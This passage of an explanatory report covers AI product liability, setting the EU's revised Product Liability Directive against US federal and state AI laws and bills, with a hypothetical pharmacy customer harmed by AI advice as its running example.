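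The EU did adopt the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person does not have to prove carelessness, and can claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. In the example, the component maker could be the model's developer. Courts can order disclosure of evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

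The directive also addresses some of the objections to developer liability. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that uses a small software firm's component can agree not to recover the cost of a claim from that firm. The customer could still face the old dispute about information. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held under the previous directive that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The customer would have to argue that the defect lies in the software, and that argument is stronger now that software is plainly covered.

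### American law after the meeting

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, but it did not give injured people a right to compensation. In a December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump threatened to withhold federal funds. Schatz responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to block that order, and Jacobs co-sponsored the House version, according to Maui Now.

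States have continued to pass AI laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe three that apply to the largest developers. California has also passed two laws that affect lawsuits more directly, including the companion chatbot law listed in The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*.

| State law | In force | Main requirement | Effect on an injured person's claim |
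|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | No new right to compensation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | No new right to compensation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Audits, not compensation |
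| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Safeguards for users of companion chatbots | People injured by a violation can sue for damages |
| California AB 316 | January 2026 | Bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously | Removes one defence, but the claimant must still prove the case |

SB 243 would not help the pharmacy's customer, because it concerns companion chatbots. AB 316 might help, because neither the pharmacy nor the developer could escape a California claim by arguing that the model had acted on its own, though each could still blame the other.

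In Congress, the bill that comes closest to addressing her problem is the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers, and in some circumstances deployers, in federal court. Hawley and Blumenthal have pursued parts of their framework in separate bills. One would let people sue companies that use their personal data or copyrighted work without consent. According to Senator Hawley's office, Blumenthal said people needed legal remedies of their own, "not relying on government enforcement alone". Another would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before release, the closest equivalent to the licence the two senators proposed in 2023.

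Bills about specific harms have made more progress. According to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker June 2026* (2026), the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, on 13 January 2026. In May, a Senate committee sent the full chamber a bill on chatbots and minors, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026). Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that in June the committee approved a bill requiring platforms to remove deepfakes not licensed by the person shown.

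Klobuchar has moved towards broader regulation. In September 2026 she was negotiating with Republican senators over a bill on potentially catastrophic risks, according to KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to assess and report serious risks and take steps to prevent harm. As KFGO described them, these duties are closer to those in the New York and California laws than to the right to sue that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023.
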